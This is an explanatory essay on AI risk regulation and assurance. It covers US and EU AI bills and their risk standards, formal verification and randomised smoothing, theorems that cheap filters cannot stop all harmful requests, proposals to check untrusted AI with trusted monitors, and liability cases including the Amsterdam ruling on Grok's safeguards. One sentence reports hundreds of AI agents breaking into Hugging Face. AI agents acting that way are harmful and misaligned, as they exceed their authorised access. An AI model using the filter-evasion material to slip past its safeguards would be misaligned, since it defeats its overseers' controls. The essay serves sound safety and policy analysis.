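The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the case in 2007. It held that the directive did not require governments to make employers liable without fault. The Commission had to prove that the British wording broke EU law, and it had not done so.

"Reasonably practicable" is stricter than it sounds. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed, the English Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer who could avoid £10,000 of expected harm by spending £15,000 would usually have to spend it. Under the 1974 Act, once prosecutors show that workers faced a risk, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Courts can apply this acceptable-risk rule without naming an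 acceptable level of risk, because they compare each precaution with its cost.

### Assurance, care and disclosure in AI law

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered the largest AI models and aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon that a model had helped to build. The versions that legislators debated that spring and summer would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. Accountants use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the bill's drafters added that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Companies still worried that the phrase would make them vouch for something nobody could know.

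In August 2024 Wiener replaced the bill's requirement of "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care", as in negligence cases. He also dropped the threat of perjury charges over what developers certified to the state. The new standard was a significant change because it applied to the developer's conduct instead of requiring assurance about the model in advance. In a lawsuit, the state's attorney general would generally have had to prove that the developer had not taken enough care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. California's replacement, SB 53 of 2025, has no general standard of care but requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

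New York also dropped a limit on risk from its AI law. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the prohibition. The final law takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A developer can violate it by failing to follow its own framework, but not merely by releasing a model that is too dangerous.

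The EU kept a standard for the product itself. Under Article 9 of its AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must reduce the risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". They must first remove as much risk through design as is technically feasible, then control the rest. They must also test the systems against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, which comes close to requiring a bounded claim. But Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. For most high-risk systems it will be the provider, though a regulator may later disagree.

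### The Senate draft of September 2026

Reasonable care returned to federal politics in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill with a "duty of care" for AI developers (Roll Call, *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026). By September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a narrower bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

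US Senate negotiators considered requiring companies to design their most advanced AI models with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

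Under this design the company has to produce evidence only when the secretary asks, so if the secretary never asked, nobody would have to produce any. The negotiators had also not settled how much power the government would have to block a release, and a "request" for proof would have little effect if an unconvincing answer had no consequences.

The draft made no progress that autumn. In mid-September, President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and quoted Cruz as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship, hoped the parties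 could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. By 4 December several other bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas would become law or whether federal rules should override state rules.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. Under its public text, risk mitigation is "acceptable" if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

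This is a strange test for catastrophes. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $100 billion, and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $1 trillion. The developer passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. If the benefits double, so does the permitted risk. Congress did not let the NRC apply this reasoning to the basic safety of a reactor. Also, the people who would enjoy the benefits of a model are not always those who would suffer the catastrophe. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. The changes it lists concern state laws, incident reports and audits, not this definition.

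### Words without numbers

Critics of these laws say that there is no agreed level of "reasonable" or "acceptable" risk for AI, so the companies will choose one themselves. The texts support this criticism, since they give numbers for the size of a disaster but not for its probability.

| Text | Harm it covers | Chance of that harm it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Anything short of an "unreasonable risk" |
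| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Anything short of an "unreasonable risk" |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Any chance that the benefits outweigh |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Foreseeable harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Whatever is "acceptable" |

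Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would identify their own thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for their frameworks and could perhaps use them to impose stricter thresholds, but the bill does not require this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with foreign rules and finds that they share four measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. These measures concern the developer's conduct and do not limit how dangerous its model may be.

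Twenty organisations made a similar complaint in a letter to the Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published on 16 September. They asked for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The signatories included Public Citizen, which had taken the FDA to court over the lipstick dyes, and the Future of Life Institute. The institute doubts that a standard of care can work at all. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it argues that the most powerful AI companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care, and proposes making them pay for catastrophes whether they took care or not.

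Defenders of open-ended standards reply that older industries also began without numerical limits on risk. The first large American nuclear power plant started up in 1957, and the NRC did not publish numerical safety goals until 1986. British judges had applied the "reasonably practicable" standard for about four decades before the country's safety regulator published figures for tolerable risk in 1988. After the benzene judgment, OSHA came to use one death per thousand workers over a working lifetime as a rough guide to whether a risk was significant, though Stevens had offered that figure as an illustration.

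The history is right, but it is less reassuring than the people who cite it suppose. While the NRC and its predecessor had no number for acceptable risk, their engineers wrote detailed rules about pipes, pumps and containment buildings. The missing number mattered much less because the agencies could also refuse a licence. Under most of the AI laws, the developer both chooses the threshold and writes the plan. OSHA eventually got its estimate by counting leukaemia cases among workers who had breathed benzene for years. A regulator could do something similar for sexual images or bad medical advice, which are common enough to count, and could set a limit for them fairly soon. This method does not suit AI catastrophes, because nobody has a count of them and getting one would mean waiting for them to happen.

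Some politicians now want officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee next year, proposed in October that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal science agency, write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Her plan doesn't include a number either, but it would give someone outside the companies the job of finding one.

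### Making the developer show it

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) set out the most developed version of this approach for AI in *Affirmative safety*. A regulator would set the thresholds, and no one could develop or deploy a high-risk system without first showing that their activities keep the risk below those thresholds. The evidence would cover the model's behavior, its training and what researchers can learn from its inner workings, along with the developer's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

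Proponents of this view borrow from fields such as nuclear power, where the operator makes the safety case and the regulator examines it. The demand for proof of no harm comes from the complaint that developers hold the evidence. This approach addresses that complaint without requiring a proof that nobody could give. The developer has to support a claim that the risk is within a limit, which someone else sets.

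Choosing the bound is probably the easier part, since it requires a judgement about how much danger people should have to bear and little data about AI. The NRC's goal was that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, an increase of about one in two million a year. A regulator could adopt the same figure for AI now. A 1% chance of human extinction spread over the next ten years, the lowest figure that OpenAI's witness called unacceptable in New York, would be about two thousand times that limit.

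Showing that a model falls below the line is harder. The four companies at that hearing could not say how large the catastrophic risk was. Strictly applied, affirmative safety would therefore stop their most capable models, which is in effect the ban that acceptable-risk rules were supposed to avoid. Its supporters can reply that weaker models could still pass, because a developer can often show that such a model lacks the ability to help build a weapon or escape control.

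Anthropic has proposed a bill that puts the burden of proof on the government instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, outside evaluators would warn the Commerce Department of an approaching catastrophe, and the department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release. If neither side could estimate the risk, the release would go ahead, much as workers were still exposed to benzene at the old limit until 1987.

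## The view that mathematics can guarantee part of the system

Even if nobody can estimate a catastrophic risk from tests or expert opinion, it may be possible to calculate an upper limit on it. Engineers do something similar before a bridge opens, using a model of steel and gravity to calculate how much weight it can carry. Some computer scientists want to do the same for AI and to back the calculation with a mathematical proof. David Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made the fullest case for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

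### Three parts of a guarantee

The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to control an insulin pump. Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood sugar enough to kill them. The world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range of values for each factor that differs between patients. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls below 3 millimoles per litre. The verifier would have to establish that, for every patient the equations describe, the chance of blood sugar falling below that level in a year of use is less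 than one in a million.

This claim is limited and has a stated condition, although the word "guaranteed" suggests more. Dalrymple and his colleagues accept that many guarantees will be probabilities. Unlike an ordinary failure rate, their claim rests on a derivation, so it covers every situation in the model, including those nobody has tested.

The approach also does not require anyone to trust the AI system. A short program can mechanically check a proof, even one that took years to find. A powerful system that nobody understands could therefore propose an action along with a proof that the action is safe, and a simple checker could reject any action without a valid proof.

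Dalrymple and his colleagues grade each of the three parts separately.

| Part | Weakest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data | A guarantee that holds without relying on any particular model of the world |
| Safety specification | None | A complete description of everything people might want, in every situation |
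| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | A formal proof |

A black-box simulator learned from data sits near the bottom of the world-model scale, below causal models that human experts have fully checked. Ordinary testing counts as a weak form of verification. Nobody knows how to reach the top level for world models or specifications in a system of any complexity, and the scales are more useful for comparing proposals than for setting targets.

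Separate grades matter for certification because "formally verified" describes only the third part, the proof. A company could have a flawless proof that its product meets a trivial specification in a crude model of the world. A certificate that mentioned only the proof would then be accurate but provide little evidence that the product is safe.

### A proved operating system

The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small version of an operating system's core program. The kernel controls which other programs can use which parts of memory and which devices. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what the specification requires. The proof rules out whole classes of common faults, such as a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it.

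Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code before the proof began, and the work on the proof found another 144. This is unusually clear evidence of what proof adds to testing, although the team was also reading its own code far more closely than most programmers do. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools for it, while designing and writing the kernel had taken about two.

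The team stated the assumptions behind the 2009 proof: the hardware worked as described, the compiler (the program that turns C into machine instructions) made no mistakes, and several hundred lines of low-level code and the start-up code were correct. Later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The assumption about hardware remains, and the main proof does not rule out one program inferring another's secrets by timing how long operations take.

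In a US defence research programme, engineers also tested the kernel against attack. They installed it on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one of the programs running on it. The hackers could crash that program but could not use it to reach the flight controls.

An AI company could use seL4 in the same way to keep a model from using files and network connections without permission. If the proof's assumptions hold, that protection doesn't depend on how capable the model is. But the model still has to send text or pictures to users through some permitted channel, and the proof doesn't cover their content.

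Nobody has extended this success to the model itself. A neural network consists of a short program and a very large set of numbers produced by training. Engineers could verify the program much as they verified the kernel, but the behaviour people worry about comes from the numbers, and no one has a specification for those. Tools that prove facts about a whole network usually handle networks with at most millions of these numbers, while large language models have hundreds of billions. The facts they prove are also modest, for instance that a particular small network for avoiding aircraft collisions never recommends a sharp left turn in a defined set of situations.

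### Rules for a self-driving car

Cars are a harder test because they move among people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They tried to define how a car must behave so that it does not cause a crash, but did not try to prove that it will never be in one, since another driver can always run into it.

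The rule for following another car gives the flavour. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it possibly can. The car behind may go on accelerating during its reaction time, and then brakes at a rate it has committed to in advance. The safe gap is the distance the rear car covers before it stops, minus the distance the front car covers:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's strongest acceleration, b is the braking it commits to, and B is the front car's hardest braking. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front one, the safe gap is about 79 metres. Under the rule in Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive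 Safety*, a car closer than this brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped.

School algebra is enough to show that, given those numbers, the rear car will not hit the front one. But if the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, it needs a gap of about 119 metres. If it has left only 79 and the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car will hit it at about 56 km/h, after the front car has already stopped. The algebra is still correct in this case, but the braking figure used in it was wrong.

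Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, used RSS as evidence that proof can work in the physical world. He wanted to start with a verified kernel, add measured failure rates for the sensors, and put the driving rules on top. He originally wrote that if others on the road obeyed the law, such cars would "only have accidents" when their sensors were wrong. A reader objected that this was plainly false, citing slippery roads, misread road layouts and unpredictable pedestrians. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added conditions, including that no pedestrian jumps out where the car cannot avoid them.

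The correction left a much weaker but still useful claim. Courts also judge human drivers by whether they caused a crash, and nobody expects them to avoid every pedestrian who runs out from behind a van. But a guarantee that a car won't be at fault doesn't guarantee that nobody will be hurt. According to Mobileye, RSS also requires a car to swerve out of its lane to avoid a sudden obstacle if it can do so without causing another collision. Passengers might well care most about this rule, but Manheim conceded that it is the hardest to satisfy and noted that the guarantee about fault does not generally need it.

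Companies also have a commercial interest in helping to define "reasonable" driving, because they then help decide when they are not to blame. Another reader quoted a document from Mobileye's website in which the company hoped a shared "safety seal" would protect carmakers from unwarranted liability. An industry presentation published by NIST, the federal standards agency, offered RSS to regulators as an "objective, technology neutral, performance benchmark". RSS could serve as one, because a regulator can measure whether a car keeps its distance.

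Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, thought that Manheim's plan followed sound engineering practice but that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A self-driving car has to recognise what is in front of it, including things its designers never thought of, and nobody can guarantee that it will notice when it meets one. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", in which "modulo" means "apart from", so that people could measure progress by how much the list of assumptions shrinks. Manheim used the phrase in his title, and certifiers would benefit from adopting it too.

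### A certificate worked through

Some claims about a neural network's behaviour can be proved. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, works on networks of any size because it needs only the network's outputs. It is a good example because its certificate can be written in one line.

Suppose the image generator's filter described earlier sorts pictures into "allowed" and "prohibited". With smoothing, the filter makes many copies of each picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and uses the network to label each one. The filter's answer is the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve, and its typical size is σ (the standard deviation), on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

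Suppose that the winning label comes up with probability at least p, and that the other label comes up with probability at most 1 − p. The answer then cannot change, whatever anybody does to the picture, as long as the size of the alteration is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A share p of the area under a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is about 1.16.

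This is because a slight alteration to a picture moves its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the network must give mostly the same answers. In the worst case, an alteration of size 0.5 lowers the winning label's probability from 99% to about 91%, and one of size 1 lowers it to about 63%. The probability can fall to 50%, where the other label might win, only when the alteration reaches size 1.16.

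Even an attacker who knows everything about the network and can search for as long as he likes will not find an alteration inside the radius that changes the answer. No amount of adversarial testing could establish this guarantee. However, the company has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

The radius is tiny, however. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker could change one of them from black to full brightness, or all of them by 0.003, which is less than one step on the 256-step scale that most image files use. Brightening the whole picture by 0.05, which many people would barely notice, is a change of about 19, nearly 17 times the radius. Cropping the picture or moving it a few pixels sideways usually exceeds the radius too.

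A company can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but this makes the pictures harder for the network to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on a standard set of photographs, the smoothed network gave a correct answer with a radius of at least 0.5 for only 49% of them. Other researchers raised this to 71% by 2022, mainly by removing noise from the pictures before the network classified them.

The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the filter's label is correct. If the filter labels a sexual picture of a real woman "allowed" with p = 0.99, the certificate guarantees that it will also allow every picture within a distance of 1.16 from that one. The mathematics relies on this distance, which has almost nothing to do with the harm. Two pictures at opposite ends of the radius humiliate her equally, and a picture of a consenting model may differ from hers only in the face.

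### Writing down "harm"

Specifying harm is the hardest part of the approach for most of the failures that worry the public. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gave misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it with the wrong date, so no test of the photograph alone can show whether it is misinformation. A chatbot's developer also can't know whether a user will put an answer in a private email or a political speech.

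In a more extreme example from biology, he argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers managed to simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Supporters objected that they had never proposed this. The first reply to Dickson's article argued that he had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and his colleagues had made. Without a theory of all disease, engineers could still try to prove that a machine that makes DNA to order will not make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, or that it refuses every order that a screening program has not cleared. Manheim added that a screening rule can be crude, turning away many harmless orders to catch nearly all the dangerous ones.

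The reply is fair to the more modest proposals, but the ambitious ones Dickson describes do exist. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both helped to write the 2024 paper, claimed that provably safe infrastructure could stop a bioterrorist at every stage, in part because AI systems for biochemical design would release only designs that were provably safe for humans. That claim does need a specification of "safe for humans", and nobody has one. A list of known pathogens is a much better specification for a proof, but an AI system might help someone design a virus that isn't on it.

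Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. The paper reports a proof that even simplified forms of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which means that computer scientists believe no method can solve them quickly in every case. This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because chip designers solve large NP-complete problems every day. The cases they meet are rarely the worst ones, and a company can design its system to avoid the hard cases. Unlimited computing power would not, however, remove the difficulty with consent or misinformation.

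### When the world model is wrong

Even with a perfect specification, the guarantee can fail if the world differs from the model. Suppose the maker of the insulin pump has proved that, if its equations are right, the chance of dangerously low blood sugar is below one in a million a year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the equations leave out something important, such as the effect of a common drug. The proof provides no bound in that case, so the true risk could be as high as about 1%, ten thousand times the certified figure. To support that figure, the company would need to be almost perfectly certain that its equations are right, which a proof cannot establish.

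Dickson's example is the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that part of the onboard computer system was free of design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming faults account for about a fifth of that risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the losses from about 50 missions in 100 to about 40, which would be a worthwhile improvement but would not guarantee a landing.

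Real computers don't always match the model used in a proof. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligence, gives the example of rowhammer. In this attack, a program changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell so quickly that the electrical disturbance alters the protected cell, even though the program never writes to it. A proof based on ideal transistors would rule the attack out, but the attack works on some real chips.

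The page's answer to its title question is "No". Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to superintelligence, but they think a literal proof of its safety is probably impossible even in principle, and they say they approve of society taking justified risks. They object that the danger is extreme and that developers are nowhere near controlling it.

Dalrymple and his colleagues knew that models can be wrong. They want world models to account for ignorance as well as chance, by covering a range of hypotheses without assuming how likely each one is. An insulin pump could also check for readings that its model did not predict, and switch to a simple fixed dose when they occur. These measures help with errors that somebody anticipated, or that show up in the readings before they cause harm. They help less when an AI system finds a way of causing harm that nobody thought to include in the model, which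 is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

Certifiers would also have to confirm that the system in use is the one in the proof. Dickson pointed out that a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot know what is running at the other end. He concluded that guarantees about physical systems would need continuous and intrusive inspection. Cryptography and tamper-resistant chips can do some of this checking by letting a server show which program it has loaded, but the guarantee then also depends on the chip maker.

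### What a cheap filter cannot do

Mathematics can also show that some guarantees are impossible. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result about filters, the safeguard that companies most often add to a finished model.

Their main theorem assumes that the filter reads a user's request before it reaches the model, runs significantly faster than the model, and cannot access the model's internal workings while in use. The filter must also let through nearly all innocent requests, and those requests must be highly varied. Finally, the theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that somebody can make quickly but nobody can solve without a fixed, long computation, however many computers they use. Cryptographers have candidates that they widely believe are secure, but they have not proved that any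 of them is.

The conclusion is that for some models no such filter can work, because somebody can easily produce harmful requests that the filter can't tell apart from innocent ones. A companion theorem gives a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise, as it might be in a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

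The theorem is easy to overstate. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) omits the theorem's conditions. Lecturers at MIT (2026) keep the most important one, teaching that input filtering alone is impossible provided that the filter is "substantially cheaper than the model it guards". The theorem also shows only that troublesome models exist, not that every model is troublesome. In the preprint, Ball and her colleagues acknowledged that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but added that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks.

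The theorem's "there exists" form matters for certification. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the peer-reviewed version, point out that an outside body that can't see inside models would need a filter that works for all of them, which the theorem rules out. A certifier therefore could not honestly state that a filter that takes little compute makes every model safe. It could perhaps certify a claim about one filter on one model whose internals it had examined, and the paper concludes that an auditing body should have access to models' internals.

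Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have a good answer to the theorem. They would reverse the filter's default, making it a gatekeeper that blocks everything without a proof of safety. The theorem doesn't apply to such a gatekeeper because it covers filters that must pass nearly every innocent request, and this one may block many of them. This works for a narrow system, such as a controller that may only open and close valves. For a general chatbot, almost no answer could come with such a proof, so the gatekeeper would block almost everything.

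Another answer is to use a guard as capable as the model. Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and suggested using it to check the actions of less trustworthy systems. He and his colleagues accept that it would have to be as intelligent as the systems it checks. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then run the untrusted system at all. A company might answer that only the untrusted system can act in the world, but it would still have to pay for two large models instead of the one large model and small filter it pays for now.

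### Proofs for components

Most of the disagreement disappears when supporters claim proofs only for components. Dickson expects verification to keep improving cars, drones and the code that runs AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), an Anthropic researcher speaking for himself, began his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* by saying that he quite liked formal verification, and objected to papers that "substantially over-claim". Both would presumably welcome a proof that a shutdown command always reaches the machines it is meant to stop, or that no single employee can copy a model's weights. These are claims about software for which people can write specifications, and failures could be very serious.

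Such proofs are also becoming easier to produce. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a neural network that had learned to add numbers. His team's automated method extracted its algorithm, rewrote it as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. He called it a toy example, and addition is among the easiest tasks to specify.

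In a larger test in 2025, Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Today's models very probably do better. A failed attempt does little harm because the checker rejects bad proofs, so a company can keep running the model until a proof passes.

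The main reason so few companies followed seL4 was that verifying a small kernel took twenty person-years, and this is becoming less of an obstacle. But these tests supplied the specification in advance. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proving theorems much sooner than with modelling the world or deciding what counts as harm, and so far he seems to be right.

In August 2025, Amazon's cloud division released a product that translates a company's written policy into logical rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. This is a useful safeguard that can, for example, keep an airline's chatbot from promising refunds that the policy excludes. The logical step is exact, but the difficulty has moved to translating everyday English into logic. Software sometimes gets that translation wrong, so although the product relies on proof, Amazon advertised an accuracy of only "up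 to 99%".

Tegmark would go further and make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, without "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compares this to the law on medicines. The comparison supports requiring numbers, but drug companies get theirs from trials on patients, and regulators don't require a mathematical proof that a drug is safe. A government that adopted his rule would have to accept the same kind of statistical evidence for AI, or wait for a proof about a system whose safe behaviour nobody knows how to specify.

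## The view that companies should pay for failures instead of promising none

A court can make a company pay for harm without knowing how often its product fails or having a specification of safe behaviour. It needs to know that the failure happened, who was hurt and what the injury is worth. Supporters of liability see this as its great advantage, because the government doesn't have to forecast a failure rate before the product goes on sale.

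The company still has to make a forecast, but it does so privately and loses money if the forecast is wrong. For example, the filter on the image generator described earlier lets through some 1,800 sexual pictures of real people in six months. If courts award each victim $20,000, the company can expect to pay $36 million. A filter that halves the failures would save it $18 million, so it would pay $10 million for one. It would not spend another $30 million to halve them again, since that would save only $9 million. About 900 people would still be harmed, and each would receive $20,000. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the classic argument for this in 1970, that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

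If only one in ten victims sues, the expected bill falls to $3.6 million, and even the first filter is no longer worth buying. This is a realistic worry for sexual images, because many victims never learn which tool made the picture, cannot afford a lawyer, or do not want to discuss it in court.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued for liability at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. The hearing dealt partly with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Hawley said that AI developers should follow the same rule as every other manufacturer. If a faulty product hurts someone, he said, "the people who made it have to pay for it" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). His position puts him at odds with much of his party, and the senators did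 not agree on what to do next.

Whether a company is liable depends largely on what counts as "faulty". American courts generally hold a manufacturer liable for a product that departs from its own design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck, however careful the manufacturer was. If the complaint is about the design itself, courts in many states expect the victim to show that a reasonable alternative was available. A filter that misses one picture in a million is probably working as its designers intended. The victim would then have to prove that the company could have used a better one, which reopens the dispute over reasonable care.

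Companies also argue that the user is to blame. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using its chatbot Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. At the same time, xAI was facing lawsuits that argued the opposite (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In one of them, a High Court claim by the British Labour MP Jess Asato tests whether a developer is liable for sexualised images that its users generate (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). The user is usually more blameworthy, but on Calabresi's reasoning the developer is the better target for liability, because it can change what Grok does for everyone, while one user can stop only his own requests.

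### The Amsterdam judgment

*Stichting Offlimits v X.AI* is the clearest example so far of a court's examination of a company's claim that its AI cannot fail. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, used summary proceedings, in which a judge can quickly issue a provisional order based on what seems plausible, without a full trial. It asked for an order backed by a penalty payment rather than for damages, which avoids the problem of victims who don't sue.

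In late December 2025, the social network X let its users edit any picture on the platform with Grok, and users produced huge numbers of sexualised images of women and children. xAI said that on 4 January it strengthened its safeguards against sexual images of children, and that by 20 January it had strictly limited images of real people in revealing clothes. Offlimits thought the safeguards were inadequate and wrote to the companies on 4 February, demanding that they stop. It received no answer and sued xAI, X Corp. and the Irish company that runs X in Europe.

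According to the Amsterdam District Court's judgment (2026), the companies' lawyers finally replied on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said its own tests had shown otherwise. The lawyers asked for the account, tool, exact prompts, dates and results of those tests so that the company could investigate.

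Later that day Offlimits tested Grok again by uploading a photograph of a real person, and obtained a video that put that person in a sexualised context. Grok did not check whether the person had consented. Offlimits sent examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

Robbert Hoving, the director of Offlimits, resented the request for details. Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits* quotes him as saying that the public are not guinea pigs and that a company should look at the risks before it releases a product. He is right that the company should do the testing, but engineers need to know how somebody got past a filter before they can fix it.

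The companies told the court that their safeguards made it impossible for Grok to respond to requests for child sexual abuse material, but they also argued that a guarantee of 100% compliance was technically impossible. The judge found these positions inconsistent (paragraph 4.15). The companies had made the first claim without qualification. If they had limited it to how the safeguards perform today, a lawyer might have argued that it was consistent with being unable to guarantee the outcome of every future attempt. The judge also wondered why the new measures covered Grok on X and on its website but apparently not the standalone app.

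Offlimits' video counted heavily against the companies. The judge wrote that the foundation had made it on the same day the companies sent their categorical denial. But the judgment's own account of the facts dates the denial to 6 March, and the 9 March letter, as the judge quotes it, only asked for details. The error hardly affects the reasoning, because a safeguard that failed on 9 March still casts doubt on a denial the companies had made on 6 March and stood by at the hearing on 12 March.

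The companies answered that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and Grok had refused. The judge thought this insufficient. It is also weak evidence because image generators work partly at random, so the same request can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. The companies damaged their case further by saying that they had never tested prompts that gave an age under 18, because such prompts are prohibited, which meant they had not tried what they claimed was impossible.

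Testing is difficult here because making such images can be a crime even for a tester. In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception for authorised testers. A company that has been unable to test for this reason can explain that, but the lack of tests is not a reason for confidence.

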